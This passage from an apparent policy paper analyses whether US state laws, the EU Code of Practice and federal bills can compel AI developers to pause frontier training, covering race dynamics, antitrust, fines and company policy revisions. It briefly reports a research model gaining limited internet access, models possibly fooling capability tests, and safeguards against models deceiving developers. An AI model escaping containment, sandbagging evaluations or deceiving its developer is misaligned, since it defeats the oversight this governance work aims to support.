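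SB 53 gives nobody that access. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, points out that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Whistleblowers may be more effective than this suggests, since many engineers would know that a run of this size was still going. But SB 53's special protections cover only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Others would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

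### Who decides, and when work resumes

A company's executives know the most about the model and have the most to lose from stopping. Stelling and colleagues found that in most frameworks it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. State officials have less of a conflict of interest, but a state may struggle to hire people who can interpret the tests.

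An outside verifier is a reasonable compromise, although a verifier paid by the developer has an incentive to please it. Illinois's audit rules partly address this. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office, would have the government license the organisations that judge whether a framework is adequate.

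The decision to start a pause should involve as little discretion as possible. A specified test result would start the pause automatically, the verifier would check the result, and the agency would settle disputes. An official would still need a separate emergency power for dangers that nobody had thought to test for. ARI similarly argues that federal law should give officials authority to act quickly if they learn of an imminent catastrophe.

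The condition for resuming should be as specific as the trigger. For example, training might resume if a hired team fails to steal a dummy set of weights from the company's servers within two weeks. If the condition is too loose, the pause can end before anyone has fixed the problem. OpenAI's 2025 clause allowed this because it required the company only to specify adequate safeguards. If nobody can meet the condition, the pause becomes a moratorium. The verifier also needs a deadline so that a slow reply does not delay the developer for weeks.

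Appeals need deadlines as well. If training continues during an appeal, a run with 50 days left may finish before the judge rules. If training stops, a developer that wins its appeal has still lost the time. It is better to stop training first and hear the appeal within days, because a developer can recover from a short delay more easily than the public can recover from a theft of dangerous weights.

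### Stop powers in other industries

American regulators already stop companies' work before a court has ruled on whether it is dangerous. Three of their powers are useful comparisons.

| Power | Trigger | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clinical hold | Unreasonable and significant risk to people in a drug trial, or too little information to assess the risk | The company answers the objections, and the FDA must reply within 30 days |
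| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) emergency order | An emergency that affects air safety | The FAA lifts the order once it accepts the fixes |
| Mine withdrawal order | An inspector finds an imminent danger | An inspector finds that the danger has gone |

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must send the FDA its plans and wait 30 days. The FDA can impose a hold during that time or later, by telephone if necessary, and must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days of imposing it. It can impose a hold because information is missing, without proving that the drug is dangerous. This is the most useful part of the arrangement for AI, because a similar rule would help with models whose test results nobody can trust.

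Other parts of the drug system do not suit AI well. Doctors can watch for harm in a small group of volunteers before a company sells a drug to millions of people, but a stolen model could cause a catastrophe the first time someone misuses it. Patents also give a drug company some protection from rivals during a delay, while an AI developer has no equivalent protection for its lead.

In March 2019, the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people. It let the plane fly again in November 2020. An AI pause duty triggered only by similar evidence would come too late. Compliance with the grounding was also much easier to check than compliance with an AI pause would be, because anyone can see whether an airliner is flying. The order resembled a ban on deploying AI models more than a pause in developing them, since Boeing kept building the planes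 until January 2020.

Aviation law offers a good timetable for appeals. When the FAA suspends a certificate with immediate effect, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether an emergency exists. The board must decide that question within five days and the whole appeal within 60.

The mining power is the closest parallel to a power to stop a training run, because it interrupts production. An inspector who finds an imminent danger can immediately order everyone out of the affected area. Federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year, so they can recognise a dangerous one. No state has inspectors with comparable experience of AI data centres, and training them would take years.

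### The race between developers

Suppose developers A and B both reach day 50 with dangerous models and poor safeguards. They are competing for a $10 billion market. If both pause or both continue, each gets $5 billion. If only one continues, it gets $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Each run that continues adds a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost each company $20 billion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion to each.

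The table gives the results in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A continues** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets $6 billion by continuing and $5 billion by pausing. If B continues, A gets $1 billion by continuing and nothing by pausing. A does better by continuing in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore continue and get $1 billion each, although they would have got $5 billion each if both had paused.

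This can happen even if neither company is reckless. A gains $3 billion of the market by continuing and takes on $2 billion of expected loss. If A believed that its run had more than a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected loss would exceed $3 billion, and A would pause even if B did not. The companies most worried about the risk are therefore the most likely to pause alone, and they would lose customers to less worried companies.

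A common rule makes pausing the better choice for each company, whatever the other does, if the expected penalty for continuing is more than $1 billion. If officials catch only half of all violations, the actual penalty has to exceed $2 billion.

Developers will reach the threshold at different times. If A gets there a month before B, a common rule stops A while B catches up. A loses its lead, but B cannot pass the threshold either until it has adequate safeguards. The rule therefore rewards whichever company prepares its safeguards first, and a company that has them ready never has to pause.

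A rule that covers only A leaves B free to continue, so A gets nothing and B gets $6 billion. The public may still benefit, because the total chance of a catastrophe falls from about 20 percent to about 10 percent. The benefit disappears if A's pause makes B's run more than twice as dangerous, perhaps because B rushes to win A's customers or because A was the more careful company. An increase that large seems possible but not likely enough to assume.

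A state rule on sales would still miss any model that a developer kept out of the state's market. A federal law would cover those models elsewhere in the United States but would not bind Chinese developers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes them as only months behind American companies. If the American lead is six months, a 30-day pause would use up a sixth of it, while a year-long pause would eliminate it. Foreign competition is therefore a much better argument against long pauses than short ones.

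### Why rivals cannot simply agree

A and B would both prefer $5 billion to $1 billion, so they have good reason to agree to pause. But their agreement could violate the Sherman Act of 1890, the main federal antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to rivals who agree to produce less. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may discourage even useful cooperation, such as joint safety testing.

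On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. That same day, the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

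The claim looks weak on the public facts. Plaintiffs in such a case must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and executives can support the same idea without committing their companies to anything. The reported exchange set no date, no limit on training and no way to check that anyone had slowed down. A serious pact would need those terms, but writing them down would make the next lawsuit much stronger.

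Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Miller is probably right about sharing test methods, but an agreement to stop training restricts competition much more directly.

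The companies seem unlikely to get an exemption soon. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that some senators tried to add one to a defence bill. But Huamani quotes Republican Senator Josh Hawley as saying there is "no world" in which he would support one, and the administration is also hostile, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Industry critics Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

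Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from regulators. One suggested that the Justice Department promptly issue business review letters, in which it tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Another doubted that officials could weigh safety against lost competition at all under the *Professional Engineers* decision. A business review letter might therefore protect joint testing but not an agreement to pause.

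A legal duty to pause largely avoids this problem, because a company that obeys a statute is not making an agreement with its rivals. The Supreme Court held in *Parker v. Brown* (1943) that the Sherman Act does not prohibit restraints that a state itself imposes. If a legislature let developers set the common threshold together, that arrangement would require active state supervision. But antitrust law is on the whole a reason to legislate a pause, since companies cannot safely arrange one themselves.

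### What a violation costs

The three laws impose similar penalties for breaking a framework, including any pause clause in it.

| Law | Maximum penalty for breaking a framework | Who can sue for it | Penalty for failing to register |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | California's attorney general | No registration duty |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | New York's attorney general | $1,000 a day |
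| SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Illinois's attorney general | $1,000 a day |

New York's maximum penalties were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul said at the signing of his state's law that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough".

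Anthropic's securities filing puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion, which is about $185 million a day, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes.

A prosecutor might argue that each day of forbidden training is a separate violation. If a run illegally continued from day 50 to day 100, the maximum penalty would then be $50 million in California and $148 million in New York or Illinois, which is still less than one day of Anthropic's revenue. The argument may also fail, because the texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly expressly set a daily penalty for failing to register but not for breaking a framework, which suggests that the drafters did not intend daily penalties for the latter.

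Daily revenue overstates the cost of a pause, however, because a company can keep selling its existing models while training is paused. The cost is the extra revenue the next model would have earned during the delay. If a new model would increase Anthropic's revenue by 10 percent, a 30-day delay would cost about $555 million in sales. With a 1 percent increase, the delay would cost about $55 million. A $1 million fine would exceed the lost sales only if the new model increased revenue by less than 0.02 percent.

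Besides being fined, a company could have embarrassing records exposed in a lawsuit and might lose customers and employees. An attorney general might also use general laws against unlawful business practices to ask a court to order the company to stop. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact but does not mention such an order, and no court has decided whether one would be available. An explicit power to seek an order would be more useful than a larger fine, because a company that ignored the order would be in contempt of court.

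A legislature could also remove the reward for a violation by banning the sale of any model trained during a required pause. In the two-company example, A would lose the $3 billion it gains by continuing alone. Even if officials caught A only half the time, its expected gain would fall to $1.5 billion, less than the $2 billion of risk it would take on.

### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

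The three laws penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for promising very little, so developers have an incentive to word their frameworks vaguely. At current fines, this incentive is small. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a company will want to break its promise, and a 50 percent chance that the state will catch and penalise it if it does. The expected fine is $100,000, which Anthropic earns in less than a minute. A company that valued the trust of its customers and staff would not give up a precise promise to save that amount. Its lawyers might still object to any avoidable liability, and they would worry about the lawsuit as well as the fine.

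The right to revise a framework further weakens the incentive to make vague promises. ARI criticises that right as a defect in the law, but it also makes precise promises safer, since a company can withdraw them before they become burdensome. SB 53 cannot have been the original cause of vague promises, because Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most of the frameworks they reviewed in 2025, before the law took effect.

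Stronger enforcement could therefore weaken frameworks. With a maximum fine of $1 billion, the same calculation gives an expected fine of $100 million, and every developer would have a good reason to promise as little as possible. Illinois's audits will have a similar but milder effect from 2028, because they increase the chance of discovering a violation.

A statute could keep developers from avoiding a pause duty through vague wording by supplying a strict default clause. The default would apply unless the developer wrote its own clause with a measurable trigger and a measurable condition for resuming. A second provision could delay any weakening of the clause for 90 days, so that a developer could not abandon its commitment partway through a training run.

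### Which problems would defeat any pause duty

The hardest problem for drafters is a capable rival that the law cannot reach. A state cannot stop a developer that neither works nor sells there, and Congress cannot stop a laboratory in China. Such a rival limits how long a pause can last before it does more harm than good. It would make the duty pointless only if it were already as capable as the paused developer, or if the pause made the rival's work much more dangerous.

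An inspector with good access could probably confirm that a known training run had stopped, but not that the company had no secret run on rented chips abroad. If models can reliably fool tests for dangerous abilities, any trigger based on those abilities would be useless, but a trigger based on server security would not be affected.

Legislators could fix the other defects with better wording, more money or broader powers. The hardest to fix would be the shortage of qualified inspectors, which makes a state agency with a general stop power less realistic than a clause that a developer writes and an outside verifier checks. Raising the small fines requires no new science, but even the $10 million fines in earlier versions of the California and New York laws were far below the $1 billion that would change the choice in the two-company example.

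## How developers have acted since the laws took effect

Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Later in 2026, OpenAI twice stopped some of its training, although no state law required it to. SB 53 seems to have had little to do with either company's decisions. Both companies make their strongest promises in voluntary documents, which California probably cannot enforce. The first public allegation that a developer broke its framework has led to no known penalty.

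### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise

Under version 2.2 of its scaling policy, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections for models that could help novices make known biological weapons. But for a model that can automate AI research, it now only recommends that the industry have strong protection against theft by the best-equipped governments. Anthropic's own plan for such a model includes ambitious security research and central logs of its AI development, and the company promises a delay only in limited circumstances.

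Two new publications partly replace the old promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic describes as non-binding. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, explains whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks, so the public could learn that Anthropic considers the danger high and is continuing anyway. If the case for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

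Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting its policy. First, its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results were not good evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Second, Anthropic thought the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, it thought one company might be unable to build the protections that the old policy implied for future models.

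In the policy, Anthropic argues that a careful developer that paused alone could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the two-company example, a pause makes the world less safe only if it more than doubles the danger of the rival's run. Anthropic also expects a developer that paused to lose its ability to do safety research, but does not estimate how much difference that would make.

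Uncertainty about tests is a better reason to avoid a vague trigger than to avoid pausing. Anthropic had already responded to such uncertainty with caution, as when it added new safeguards in May 2025. It also says the old policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests. The prospect of a self-imposed delay seems to have changed the company's priorities even though no pause took place.

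### Criticism and replies

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, researchers at the think tank GovAI, argue that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They reason that breaking an explicit promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, while disclosing a high risk in a Risk Report probably will not. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. They report that some people have lost trust in Anthropic because it let them believe the promise was firmer than it was, when it had an exception in case rivals were less careful.

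They still support the change on balance, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They think the company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because it is honest.

Anthropic had a fourth option, which was to keep a narrower promise to pause if its existing protections failed. Because it still promises to maintain those protections, the narrower promise would have added little burden unless they failed.

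Williams and Freund report that one reason for the rewrite was that a developer has an incentive not to admit that its model has crossed a threshold if crossing it means an expensive delay. A legal duty to pause would create the same incentive, probably a stronger one, unless someone outside the company decided whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Williams and Freund also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should press harder for regulation. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that frontier developers answer to a government agency "with the authority to act on the results" of safety tests. This goes much further than its position in 2024, when it objected to California seeking court orders before any harm had occurred. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the proposed power applies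 to deployment, not training.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Version 3.0 contains two promises to delay development and deployment. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic would then delay as needed until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second applies if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic would then delay until it matched their overall level of protection.

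Neither promise covers a close race against a developer with weak safeguards, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic's competitive position most. The promise to match careful competitors helps a little, because a rival that invests in safety has less reason to fear that Anthropic will take advantage of its caution. But Anthropic would need strong evidence of what its rivals were doing, and it expects that it will often lack enough information.

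A "highly capable" model is one that can automate or greatly speed up research. The hypothetical model on day 50 can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, but that ability alone would not trigger either promise. The company's weak server security would breach Anthropic's separate commitment to maintain its existing protections. Williams and Freund point out that even then, it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause.

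Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April, it clarified that it was free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, and said this had also been true under version 3.0. In version 3.4, from 8 July, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even if neither promise applies, but it does not commit to doing so.

Changes to the definition of "highly capable" may matter more, because they affect when Anthropic has to delay. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.4, Anthropic's models qualify if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause.

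Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace, but automated research kept it steady. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without that research. Anthropic explains that this would not meet the test for faster progress, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. The clarification rules out a reading under which Anthropic would have crossed the threshold sooner.

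Other revisions changed who can check Anthropic's judgement. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. But in July, Anthropic stopped guaranteeing that all employees with regular clearance would see a completely unredacted report, and now guarantees this for at least 200 staff.

### A promise outside the enforceable document

SB 53 probably never made Anthropic's old promise legally binding. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and said that its scaling policy would remain voluntary. Both documents have since changed.

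| Date | Voluntary scaling policy | Compliance framework |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Version 2.2 promises a pause | First version |
| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 drops the promise | No change |
| 2 March 2026 | No change | Revised risk tiers |
| 2 April 2026 | Version 3.1 clarifies that Anthropic may pause | No change |
| 8 June 2026 | No change | Revised thresholds for weapons and automated research |
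| 8 July 2026 | Version 3.4 revises the research threshold | No change |
| 24 July 2026 | No change | Revised research threshold to match version 3.4 |

The compliance framework does not appear to contain the old pause commitment. When Anthropic announced the framework, it described risk tiers, mitigations, model weight protection and incident response, but no commitment to stop training. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides better evidence, because it checked whether commitments that disappeared from the scaling policy had moved to the compliance framework. It found that the commitments on security audits had moved there. It classed the pause as weakened, replaced by Anthropic's conditional promise to delay when it is in the lead, and classed a commitment to delete model weights in some circumstances as removed.

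Neither Anthropic nor Williams and Freund named legal exposure as a reason for the company's decision to drop the pause. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence that legal exposure played no part, because a company might be reluctant to admit such a motive. The separate compliance framework is stronger evidence, because it had already removed most of the legal risk. Some risk remained, since a court might have treated the two documents as one framework.

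SB 53 may instead have influenced which documents companies put their commitments in. Anthropic created its compliance framework less than two weeks before the law took effect, and OpenAI published a similar document in May. In December, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Anthropic abandoned its pause commitment openly, but it could do so without changing the document that the law covers.

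The public also cannot check how the compliance framework has changed. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions from the website that hosted them, leaving only the company's own list of changes.

### Did companies weaken their policies faster?

Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. He split them into 710 commitments and counted a change as material if it affected, for example, a commitment's trigger, scope, strength or consequences. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment.

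The 75 percent figure leaves out the 173 new commitments that Zhu found. If each counts as a strengthening, the share of changes that weakened the frameworks falls to about 48 percent. This calculation favors the companies, because a new duty to publish a report does not necessarily make up for the loss of a duty to stop. Still, the 75 percent figure cannot show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

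SB 53 doesn't seem to have made revisions more likely to weaken existing commitments. The share of revisions that weakened them was lower after the law took effect, and lower still if Anthropic's large February rewrite is excluded.

| | Before 1 January 2026 | After 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven developers | 113 of 144 (78%) | 117 of 162 (72%) |
| Without Anthropic | 66 of 87 (76%) | 61 of 102 (60%) |

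The fall from 78 to 72 percent could easily be due to chance. If every change were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from a fall of about 16 percentage points to a rise of about three. The true uncertainty is greater, because one company usually makes many related changes at once. The date is also an imperfect dividing line. xAI published a new framework on 30 December 2025, presumably in preparation for the law, but it counts as an earlier revision. The later group includes the South Korean company Naver, which SB 53 may not cover.

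These shares measure the direction of changes but not their speed. The later revisions produced 117 weakenings in about five months, while the earlier ones produced 113 in just over 14 months. But several developers published their first frameworks only in February 2025, so there were more frameworks to revise by 2026. Without a comparison group of developers that no such law covers, there is no good way to separate the law's effect from that growth or from competitive pressure.

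A pause belongs to the category that Zhu calls consequences, meaning what a developer must do after a particular test result. He found 60 material changes of this kind. His tables do not show how many were weakenings, but the appendices quote several, and they include changes from before the law:

- In October 2024, Anthropic replaced a broad commitment to pause or delay with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", although it kept a narrower rule on pausing training. Its changelog did not identify the change.
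- In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a provision that let it consider competitors' risks when deciding whether to deploy a model.
- In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general pause and the commitment to delete weights.
- In April 2026, Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and announced the change.

Meta's change is less drastic than it sounds, because its earlier policy also called for mitigations and the new one still bars external release without strong evidence that the mitigations work.

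Zhu found that developers' published accounts of their revisions omitted 30 percent of material changes and described another 34 percent only in general terms. Anthropic made clear in February that it had dropped its commitment to pause, but it did not mention 27 of that revision's 86 material changes. One of the 27 was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

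xAI published no account of its revisions, including one on 30 June 2026. That revision replaced a numerical limit, a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on a test called MASK, with a general standard of acceptable risk. It is the sort of change one would expect if enforceable promises became vaguer. But Google DeepMind had deleted a numerical example from one of its thresholds in September 2025, before the law applied, so companies evidently have other reasons for avoiding numbers. If xAI was a large frontier developer and its June changes were a "material modification", SB 53 required it to publish a justification. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law.

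The study's main weakness is that only its author, Zhu, checked the coding by hand. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the original classification and carried out all the independent checks. Their classifications closely matched Zhu's on whether a commitment had become weaker, but much less so on whether a company had properly announced the change. His findings on the first question are therefore more reliable than those on the second.

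### The first alleged breach

The first public test of SB 53's duty to comply with a framework concerned a model that OpenAI had already released. In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that the release broke the law. It argued that the framework required safeguards against such a model deceiving its developer or otherwise acting against the developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

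OpenAI denied breaking SB 53 and called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had intended to require those safeguards only for models that had High cybersecurity ability and could also work independently for long periods, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

The attorney general does not appear to have taken any public action in the ten months since. The state can investigate in private, so the lack of public action does not mean that California accepted OpenAI's explanation. If the state sued, a court would have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework was the document SB 53 covered. The state could have argued this more easily in February than after OpenAI published its separate Frontier Governance Framework in May. The court would also have to decide how to read an unclear promise. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but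 they are cautious about imposing penalties under unclear rules.

The dispute suggests that a pause clause would be harder to enforce than a rule about release. The Midas Project was able to compare OpenAI's safety report for the model with its framework within days of the launch because both were public. If OpenAI had instead ignored a pause clause during training, there might have been no report to compare.

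### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the second half of 2026. Axios reported the first pause on 18 August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The pause lasted two weeks and covered only some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. At the time, OpenAI was revising its safety rules after an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

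In the second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment barriers for weaknesses. A central system can also stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

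These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can interrupt and restart frontier training. They also show that a company will sometimes accept a cost far above the fines in the state laws. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, an 11-day delay to a model that would increase sales by 10 percent would cost about $200 million. OpenAI's cost may have been quite different, but it would have to be about 200 times smaller to match a $1 million fine.

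OpenAI's September pause does not show that a legal duty to pause is unnecessary. It followed a specific failure that the company could fix in days. A company might be much less willing to stop for months because of an uncertain test result, particularly if a rival were about to overtake it. The public also knows only about the pauses that companies disclose, not the times they considered stopping and decided to continue.

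OpenAI may have paused for reasons besides safety. Its agents had caused several public incidents, and legislators were considering stricter rules, so a pause could also protect its reputation. If so, the pause would be just as useful, but it would be a poor guide to what the company would do under less public scrutiny.

A legal duty would also have changed who controlled the September pause. OpenAI decided when to stop, which work to pause and when its new controls were good enough to resume. Under a well-drafted clause, the conditions for stopping and resuming would have been set before the model reached the internet, and an outside verifier would have checked the repairs before training restarted.

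## Legal instruments and bills that do provide for a stop

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers agree not to continue developing a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. The laws in California, New York and Illinois have no such rule. Congress has not passed any of the at least eight federal proposals that would let an official or a court block, shut down or ban a dangerous model, and only three of those proposals clearly apply to training.

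### The European rule

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which enforces the act against developers of general-purpose models, published the code's final text in July 2025. Under Measure 4.2 of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they determine that its systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most capable models) are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the developer must reduce them before proceeding. It has to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and reassess the risks.

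The developer decides what counts as acceptable, but it has less freedom than under SB 53. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It must add a safety margin in case tests understate the model's abilities or attackers get around its safeguards. It must also justify how its criteria keep the risk acceptable, whereas SB 53 only requires a developer to describe its thresholds and how it uses them.

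In the example of the 100-day training run, the model would pass the EU's computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations on day 7. It would not pass the American threshold, which is ten times higher, until day 67. If the developer's framework treats the combination of a dangerous model and weak server security on day 50 as unacceptable, the developer has to stop the run until it has fixed the servers.

The Code requires a full risk assessment before release, but during training a developer can rely on lighter tests at trigger points of its own choosing. The developer should look more closely if a light test gives a worrying result. This leaves a gap, because a developer with no trigger point near day 50 might not run the test that would lead it to stop.

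A developer could also loosen its criteria after a bad test result. It would need to explain the change in a changelog, give the AI Office (the Commission's supervisory unit) the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, and keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art". The last condition is weaker when the whole industry loosens its commitments. After Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, a rival could more easily argue that the best current practice did not include such a promise.

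### How binding the Code is

A company that breaks Measure 4.2 does not automatically break the law. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance with the AI Act by other appropriate methods. The binding duty is in Article 55 of the act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including risks from development. If a developer ignored its own criteria, the Commission would therefore have to show that the developer had also failed to meet this broader duty. The breach would be useful evidence, but the developer could argue that it had controlled the risk in some other way.

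Whether the act applies to training runs is also debatable. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run and expect developers to manage systemic risk from then on. A developer that intended to sell the finished model in Europe would have difficulty dismissing that guidance, while one that kept the model for its own staff would have a better case for doing so.

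The Commission's enforcement powers under the act began on 2 August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, and require a developer to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. No provision expressly lets the Commission order a company to stop training, but it can require mitigation if its own evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. It can also make commitments that a developer offers during talks binding, so a pause could become compulsory if a developer offered one.

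Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic's annual revenue would be $68 billion, and 3 percent of that is about $2 billion. The act uses the previous year's turnover, so the maximum would be lower while the company is growing this fast. A $2 billion fine would change the choice in the two-company example, even if officials caught only half of all violations.

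The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine, restriction or recall under these powers so far. Staffing may be a constraint. The chairs who led the drafting recommended, when they presented the safety chapter, expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people and changing its hiring rules to attract technical experts.

### Why companies accepted it

The rule against proceeding survived nine months of drafting, during which developers, civil society groups and independent experts commented on successive versions. Under the March 2025 draft, signatories already had to compare a model's risks with criteria set in advance and use the result to decide whether to continue. The chairs acknowledged difficult trade-offs, and letting developers set their own criteria was probably one of them, since a limit chosen by the Commission would have met far more resistance.

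Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral all signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 4.2, and Meta refused to sign. Most of the companies covered by the American laws were therefore willing, in Europe, to accept a rule against proceeding. They had a strong reason to sign, because the binding duties applied to them anyway and the Code offered a recognised way to comply. That makes it harder to infer that they would have accepted the same rule in California, where opposing the bill might have left them with no duty at all.

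The Code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months before Newsom signed SB 53, so California's legislators had an example of how to draft such a clause. They could have copied its approach by requiring each developer to set measurable limits and forbidding it to proceed beyond them, though they would have had to adapt some of the wording to American law.

### The proposals in Congress

Measure 4.2 leaves the decision about whether to stop with the developer, while most of the American federal proposals give it to an official.

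| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What can stop | Judge needed first? | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Development, internal use and release | No | Bars new state duties on three subjects |
| MONITOR Act | Lack of approval | Commerce Department regulator | Release | No | Keeps stronger laws |
| SAFE AI Act | Failed safety standard, breach of a growth limit, or serious and immediate danger | Commerce Department | Capability growth, internal use and release | No | Keeps stronger laws |
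| Senate duty-of-care draft | Unsafe model | Federal government | Release | Unclear | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Judge, at Commerce's request | Release or use | Yes | Overrides some laws |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or listed "precursor" traits | Congress, through the ban itself | Development | No | Unclear |

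General administrative law would normally allow a developer to challenge a final order from the Commerce Department in federal court. The order would usually stay in force during the challenge unless the judge suspended it. Under Anthropic's draft, the model instead stays available until the government has persuaded a judge.

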